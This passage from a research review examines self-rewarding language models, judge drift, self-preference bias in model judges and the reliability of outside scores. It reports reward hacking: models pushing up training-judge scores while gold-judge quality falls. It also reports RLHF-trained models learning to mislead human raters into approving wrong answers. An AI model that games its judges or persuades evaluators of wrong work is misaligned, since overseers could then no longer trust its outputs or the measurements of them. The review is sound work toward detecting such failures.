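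The same two rounds of judge training raised the mean score of unchanged responses from 4.1 to above 4.7. Yet in round 2, none of the three measures fell more than a fraction of a point below its level after training on the judging examples. This is about the clearest case of scores drifting upward while still ranking responses usefully.

### Falling win rates on Mistral-7B

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) obtained much weaker results with the original procedure. They trained two versions of the language model Mistral-7B for three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. One version was already an instruction-following model, and the other was a pretrained model that they first fine-tuned.

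| Round | Instruct model: length-controlled | Raw | Mean length | Pretrained model: length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23.52% | 16.14% | 1,549 | 10.65% | 6.35% |
| 1 | 26.74% | 26.09% | 1,916 | 12.58% | 7.33% |
| 2 | 24.82% | 27.20% | 2,446 | 11.37% | 7.58% |
| 3 | 24.01% | 28.44% | 2,871 | 10.74% | 7.22% |

For the instruct model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 26.74% after round 1 to 24.01% after round 3, slightly above its level before training. The raw win rate rose in every round, but so did response length. The 2.7-point fall could be due to chance in a test of 805 instructions, although the other model followed the same pattern. It is safer to conclude that rounds 2 and 3 brought no detectable improvement after controlling for length.

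The judges' accuracy may explain this. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, the judge based on the pretrained model was right about 50% of the time and the one based on the instruct model about 60%, excluding ties. By the earlier formula, the net push towards better responses would be close to zero for the first and 0.2 for the second. Better labels helped the pretrained version, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 15.9% over three rounds when an outside reward model supplied them.

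The order of the scores was also unstable. DPO gives a model a second, implicit way to judge a response, by how much training has raised its probability. On pairs the model has just trained on, this implicit reward usually reproduces the old labels. The new judge disagreed with it on 48% to 50% of those pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues note that some disagreement could mean the judge had improved, but a judge with an accuracy near 50% can't have improved much.

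### Judging when responses become alike

Mistral-7B does not have to be a weak judge. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used plain self-rewarding as a baseline, and the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 25.5% in its best round. Llama-3.1-8B improved in all four rounds, from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. The two teams used different judging examples. Wang and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o and kept only those that reproduced the existing ranking of the responses, which may have given their models a better start as judges.

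Even in this successful run, the training pairs became less informative. GPT-4o-mini scored the winners and losers from each round, and the difference between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that winners and losers improve together until DPO has little left to learn from. A judge that picked worse pairs would also reduce the difference in GPT-4o-mini's scores, so both causes may have contributed.

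Similar responses make the judge less accurate even if its ability stays the same. Suppose two responses differ in quality by $\Delta$ and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The judge then orders them correctly with probability

$$
P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a difference of 0.9 points gives an accuracy of 90%, while a difference of 0.1 gives 56%. Tests on a fixed set of responses miss this decline because their pairs don't become harder.

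To keep the two responses in each pair distinct, Wang and colleagues took the losing response from the starting model when it had produced a lower-scoring one, and the winning response from a temporary model trained one step ahead. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B then reached 27.9%. Scores from AutoJ-13B, an outside judge with 13 billion parameters, also led to better results than self-scores in both versions of the procedure, while the 6-billion-parameter AutoJ did about as well as self-judging.

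### The 2026 theory

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a preprint from January 2026, gives a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. The reward is the log of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ assigns to a response, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. An exact update with this reward sharpens the model's existing preferences, much as majority rewards do. It raises every response's probability to some power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three responses become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

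The proof assumes that the model can represent the exact optimum of the update. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the model gives its most probable response $y^*$ a probability of at least $c$, and that this response leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. Let $n$ be the number of training examples per round, $T$ the number of rounds and $\kappa_0$ the average of $1/\pi_0(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts for the starting model. Up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

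$$
\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y^* \mid x) \le 1 - \delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{F + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}
$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is still not confident, meaning it gives its own top response a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. The term $F$ does not change with the number of rounds, while $I_T$ reflects the effect of a poor starting model and shrinks exponentially with each round. The paper gives this as the reason repeated rounds succeed where a single update would fail.

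However, the definitions limit how much more rounds can help. Because $c$ is the lowest confidence over all prompts and rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore never larger than $F$, so even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound.

The guarantee covers the model's confidence, not the quality of its responses. A model could satisfy it even if its most probable response to every prompt were wrong. The self-score also rises by construction. When the probability of that response rises from 0.5 to 0.95, its reward rises from −0.69 to −0.05, regardless of how outside raters score it.

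The theory also doesn't cover a rubric judge whose scoring drifts. A rubric judge reads a response and writes a score, which can become more generous without any change in the response's probability. The Mistral-7B results suggest how far scores and probabilities can diverge, since the judge's verdicts disagreed with a probability-based reward on about half of the pairs. That reward compared probabilities before and after training, so it isn't identical to the one in the theory.

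### Ten rounds with a judge that also trains

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) extended training to ten rounds with three roles. A challenger writes difficult tasks, a solver responds to them and a judge scores the responses. The challenger and solver started from the same Qwen model, but the judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data. The experiment therefore tests a judge that trains alongside the model it scores, not a model that grades itself.

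The judge trains on pairs of responses that are ranked without using its own scores. In half of the pairs, the solver's response is labeled better than the challenger's, because only the solver trains to respond well. In the other half, a response assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is labeled better than the solver's direct response. To check these labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses. Its choices matched 87.9% of the labels for solver and challenger pairs in round 1 and about 66% later. For pairs of assembled and direct responses, they matched only 21.1% in round 1, but more than half from round 4 and 70% to 80% in later rounds.

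With Qwen3-4B-Base, average performance rose over all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable requirements and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. A version with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 and 4.4 points lower, respectively. Chu and colleagues argue that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish.

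The judge also improved on an independent test, RM-Bench, where its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better response has the plainer style. Accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so a polished style misled the judge less often.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which the frozen judge preserved quality and the changing judge lowered it. The difference may come from where the judge gets its training signal. In the earlier experiment, errors in the corrupted labels could feed back into the model's judging, while in J-Zero, errors in the judge's scores do not determine the labels it learns from.

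The J-Zero results also have limits. The researchers chose the best round using the same benchmarks they report, and a smaller Llama model gained only 1.9 points on the first group of tests and 0.4 on the second. They also don't plot the judge's mean score by round, so the score gap is unknown. The judge's loss depends only on differences between scores, so all of its scores could drift upward together without changing the loss.

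Such drift could still affect the rest of the loop. The procedure converts each raw score to a reward between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Raw scores of 1 and 2 become 0.73 and 0.88, while scores of 5 and 6 become 0.993 and 0.998. J-Zero selects tasks by how much the rewards of different responses vary, so higher raw scores overall would shrink the reward gap between good and bad responses used in that step, even if their order stayed the same.

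### Conditions for a small gap

These experiments mostly report judge accuracy and win rates, not the gap between self-assigned and outside scores, so the conditions for a small gap are partly inference. Training can also succeed without producing a small gap, because training on the order of responses doesn't hold the overall level of the scores steady.

The level of a judge's scores is more likely to stay stable if no part of the training rewards giving high scores. The original Self-Rewarding procedure doesn't reward this, although its judge can still drift as a side effect. Meta-Rewarding does, because its meta-judge favours judgments with higher scores. The setup in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* does so most directly, because the grade is itself the reward.

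The judge also needs to rank responses well from the start, and in the successful runs this ability came partly from outside sources. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings, Wang and colleagues used evaluations by GPT-4o, and Chu and colleagues started with a trained reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges still rely on supervised initial training, human-written prompts or human-defined judging formats. If the judge's accuracy is near 50%, more rounds only give the model more chances to learn the judge's consistent errors.

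Both conditions can hold at the start and fail later. Responses may become more alike, which makes them harder to rank, or longer, which raises the self-score more than the outside score if the judge overvalues length. When scores are near the maximum, the gap can look small even if it isn't. If answers are marked right or wrong and most are right, the judge can overrate only the few wrong ones, so the gap stays small even if it accepts most of them.

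Choosing the number of rounds therefore requires an outside measure that the model's usual shortcuts don't raise. For the Mistral instruct model, using the length-controlled win rate would have meant stopping after round 1, while using the raw win rate would have meant continuing through round 3.

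## How reliable are the outside scores?

Outside raters make errors too, and the score gap hides any error that they share with the model's own judge. Let the self-score of a response be its true quality plus the judge's error $e_s$, and let the outside score be the same quality plus the outside rater's error $e_o$. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the quality:

$$
G = \bar e_s - \bar e_o
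$$

The gap therefore measures the difference between the two raters' errors, not the size of either. Suppose a model learns to write in a confident style that doesn't improve its responses, and it overrates this style by 0.5 points when it scores them. The table uses invented numbers to compare two outside raters, one that also overrates the style by 0.5 points and one that gives it no extra credit.

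| | Old responses | New responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Self-score | 3.7 | 4.2 | +0.5 |
| Outside score, rater who overrates the style | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Outside score, indifferent rater | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Gap with the first rater | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gap with the indifferent rater | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |

With the first rater, the gap stays the same and the outside score rises, so the training looks like a success. If that rater overrated the style by only 0.3, the gap would grow by 0.2, still less than half the real inflation.

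Shared errors also distort ranking accuracy. Suppose the judge and the outside rater each order 80% of pairs correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of pairs. If they misorder the same pairs, they agree on all of them, and the judge appears perfect.

### Independence and cost

| Outside score | Independence from the trained model | Cost | Errors it may share with the model's own judge |
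|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match check | High | Very low once an answer key exists | Few, since it ignores style |
| Reference-based metric | Fairly high | Low, but every prompt needs a reference | Preference for conventional wording |
| Human experts | High | Highest | Trust in plausible work when time is short |
| Crowd raters | Lower if the judge learned from similar ratings | High | Preference for length, confidence and polish |
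| Other models | Depends on how similar they are | Low | Factual mistakes and tastes in style |
| Frozen earlier judge | Very low | Low | Nearly all of them |

Exact-match checks also have errors. They give credit for lucky guesses, which matters most when a question has only two options, and for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They measure only correctness, so they cannot show whether an essay or a piece of advice has improved.

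A frozen copy of an earlier judge is useful for measuring judge drift. But if its scores selected training pairs in an earlier round, it is not strictly an outside rater, because training has already pushed the responses towards whatever it overrates.

Human ratings are expensive. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison took about 12 minutes, so one comparison cost about $5. At that price, three ratings for each of 400 prompts in each of four rounds would cost $24,000. Their annotators also wrote reasons for their choices on five criteria, so a single overall grade should cost less.

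### Judges that make the same mistakes

A common precaution is to use a different model as the outside judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour models that merely resemble them. They measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

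$$
\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}
$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the probability that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own answer probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models would reach if they gave the correct option average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ and spread the rest evenly over the other $n-1$ options. If both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, the expected agreement is about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

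Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers, and measured similarity and accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% to 41%).

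Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across all judges. Part of this reflects ability, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do.

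If an outside judge overrates a model similar to itself by the same amount in every round, the measured gap between self-assigned and outside scores will be too small, but its growth will be correct. The measured growth will also be too small if training makes the model more like the outside judge, or if both judges overrate the same new habits. The errors that spread across model families in Zhou's arithmetic experiment are an example of habits that both judges could overrate.

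Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid this. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their paper is from February 2025, so it does not show whether the trend continued in newer models.

High accuracy does not guarantee a neutral judge either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked the verdicts by running the programs. GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time. But among programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as an unrelated model's.

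A panel of judges from five model families showed less self-preference than its members did individually on another set of checkable tasks, but some remained. Medical conversations have no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of such a panel as the reference. They note that this understates self-preference because every family under test also had a vote. A panel used to audit a self-rewarding run should therefore exclude models from the trained model's family. Panels also do not always improve accuracy. In the multilingual comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, the majority vote of the top five judges matched human preferences 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

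### Training against one judge and testing with another

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues followed a training judge and a stronger outside judge through whole training runs. The outside judge, which they call the gold-standard judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The experiment had four steps.

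1. The gold judge scored existing responses from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. The ordinary judges among them gave a score directly, without reasoning first.
3. Three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 117,000 new instructions for up to 1,200 steps, with one judge's score as the reward.
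4. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both scored the model's responses to 1,000 prompts that it had not trained on.

With ordinary judges, the training judge's score kept climbing, and for most models it reached the maximum of 9. The gold score rose at first, but for every model it had fallen from its peak by the end of training. Larger judges generally delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. Neither did a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

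None of the models judged itself, and the training judges stayed frozen, so the separation must have come from changes in the responses rather than from self-preference or judge drift. A self-rewarding run could have the same problem, with judge drift as well.

The training judges looked reliable before training. On existing responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Giving it grading criteria written by the gold judge for each instruction raised this to 0.90, but the gold score still fell during training. A judge's accuracy on existing responses therefore poorly predicts its accuracy on responses from a model trained to score well with it.

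The gold judge was not fully independent, because the training judges had learned from its scores. This made the judges more likely to share errors, which tend to hide a gap. The gap that Liu and colleagues found is therefore more informative than finding no gap would have been. In other runs, where the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose along with the reward, but a high gold score did not always mean high quality.

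### Human raters after training on human feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that human ratings can fail in the same way. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from a model trained on human judgments of either similar arguments or general chatbot responses. The second model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

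Human raters then judged responses from before and after training. For questions about a story, they could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For programs, they had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct. In each setting, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but the raters approved more of its responses. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

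| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human false-positive rate, before → after | Human error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training in the first setting, the raters did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not seem to explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

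The raters in this test had not supplied the training reward, but their errors resembled the reward's. For programs, the reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models' wrong responses misled raters far less often. Self-rewarding models can share errors with human raters in a similar way. For example, the judge in the original Self-Rewarding experiment learned from human rankings and may have picked up some of the same preferences.

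Humans also provided the correct answers about the stories, with three to five readers per question and no time limit. The conditions under which people rate can therefore matter as much as whether the rater is human.

### The dispute over the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes that ordinary training would have this effect. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward model saw no story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward mainly by sounding convincing. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

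The critics re-ran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not re-run the other two settings or repeat the human ratings.

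Replying in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say that many training systems shorten their inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate humans who lack time to check long texts.

The criticism weakens the paper as evidence about typical training on human feedback. It weakens the finding about the raters less, because they had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. Human approval can therefore rise even when accuracy does not, but the experiment does not show how often this happens when a model has enough information to learn the task.

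### The human evidence so far

| Study | Raters | Sample | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3, all authors of the paper | 50 instructions | Successive rounds of self-rewarding |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 graduate student | 50 examples for each of 3 models | Translations before and after self-refinement |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 annotators | 23 essays and their revisions | Steps of self-refinement |
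| Wen and colleagues | 35 experienced readers, 10 computing students | 250 questions per dataset | Responses before and after training on human feedback |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 15 trained annotators and a lead | 2,205 pairs | Responses from fixed models |

Only the first study compares successive rounds of self-rewarding training, and its sample of 50 instructions is one of the smallest. Its win rates have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a gap that grows by a few points per round. The standard error would fall to about 3 points with 250 instructions and 1.6 points with 1,000.

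The number of raters matters as well as the number of responses, because one person's habits affect everything that person rates. Among the 35 readers in the study by Wen and colleagues, the error rate rose for 71% of raters in one story setting and 76% in the other (p = 0.003 for both). For programs, it rose for nine of the ten students, but with so few raters the evidence was weaker (p = 0.049). Xu and colleagues had only one annotator, so they could not make this comparison.

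Although the samples were small, the raters were fairly well blinded. Wen and colleagues did not tell raters which model had written a response and never showed a rater the same question twice. The self-rewarding and essay studies used similar precautions. Blinding keeps raters from favouring a model they recognise, but a misleading response can still convince them.

The effect of raters' expertise is harder to judge. The programming students knew Python and could run their own tests, but they still approved almost half of the wrong programs after training. Specialists with more time might have done better, but none of these studies had both kinds of rater score the same responses.

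### Checking the outside rater

An outside score is convincing only if researchers don't use it for training or to choose which round to report, because choosing by that score favours models that happen to do well on it. Researchers can use one set of prompts for such decisions and another for the final measurement.

An outside judge's errors should also come from a different source than those of the model being trained. Before training, researchers can compare the two models' mistakes, using CAPA or a similar measure, and check whether both learned from the same ratings. Two different kinds of outside score are safer than two similar judges. For example, if human approval rises while accuracy on answer checks stays flat, the raters may have become easier to convince.

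Finally, researchers need to measure the outside rater's own accuracy on the latest round's responses. For answers that are right or wrong, the earlier formula for the share $p$ of answers that a judge accepts also applies to an outside rater with false-positive rate $f$ and false-negative rate $m$. Solving it for the model's accuracy gives

$$
A = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}
$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% before and after training, and raters reject 20% of correct answers both times. If their false-positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, as in the first setting of Wen and colleagues, their approval rate rises from 60.5% to 72.5%. A researcher who corrects the new approval rate with the old false-positive rate gets an accuracy of 81%. Correcting it with the new false-positive rate gives the true 50%.

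To measure the new rate, researchers need responses from the latest round that have been checked against answer keys or by experts with no time limit. With 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points. In this example, an error of up to that size could put the estimated accuracy anywhere from 25% to 62.5%, because the denominator is only 0.15. If the raters' false-positive and false-negative rates were both 10%, the same error would move the estimate by only about 3 points. More labelled answers can reduce the uncertainty, but when raters are this easy to mislead, giving them more time or better tools may be cheaper.
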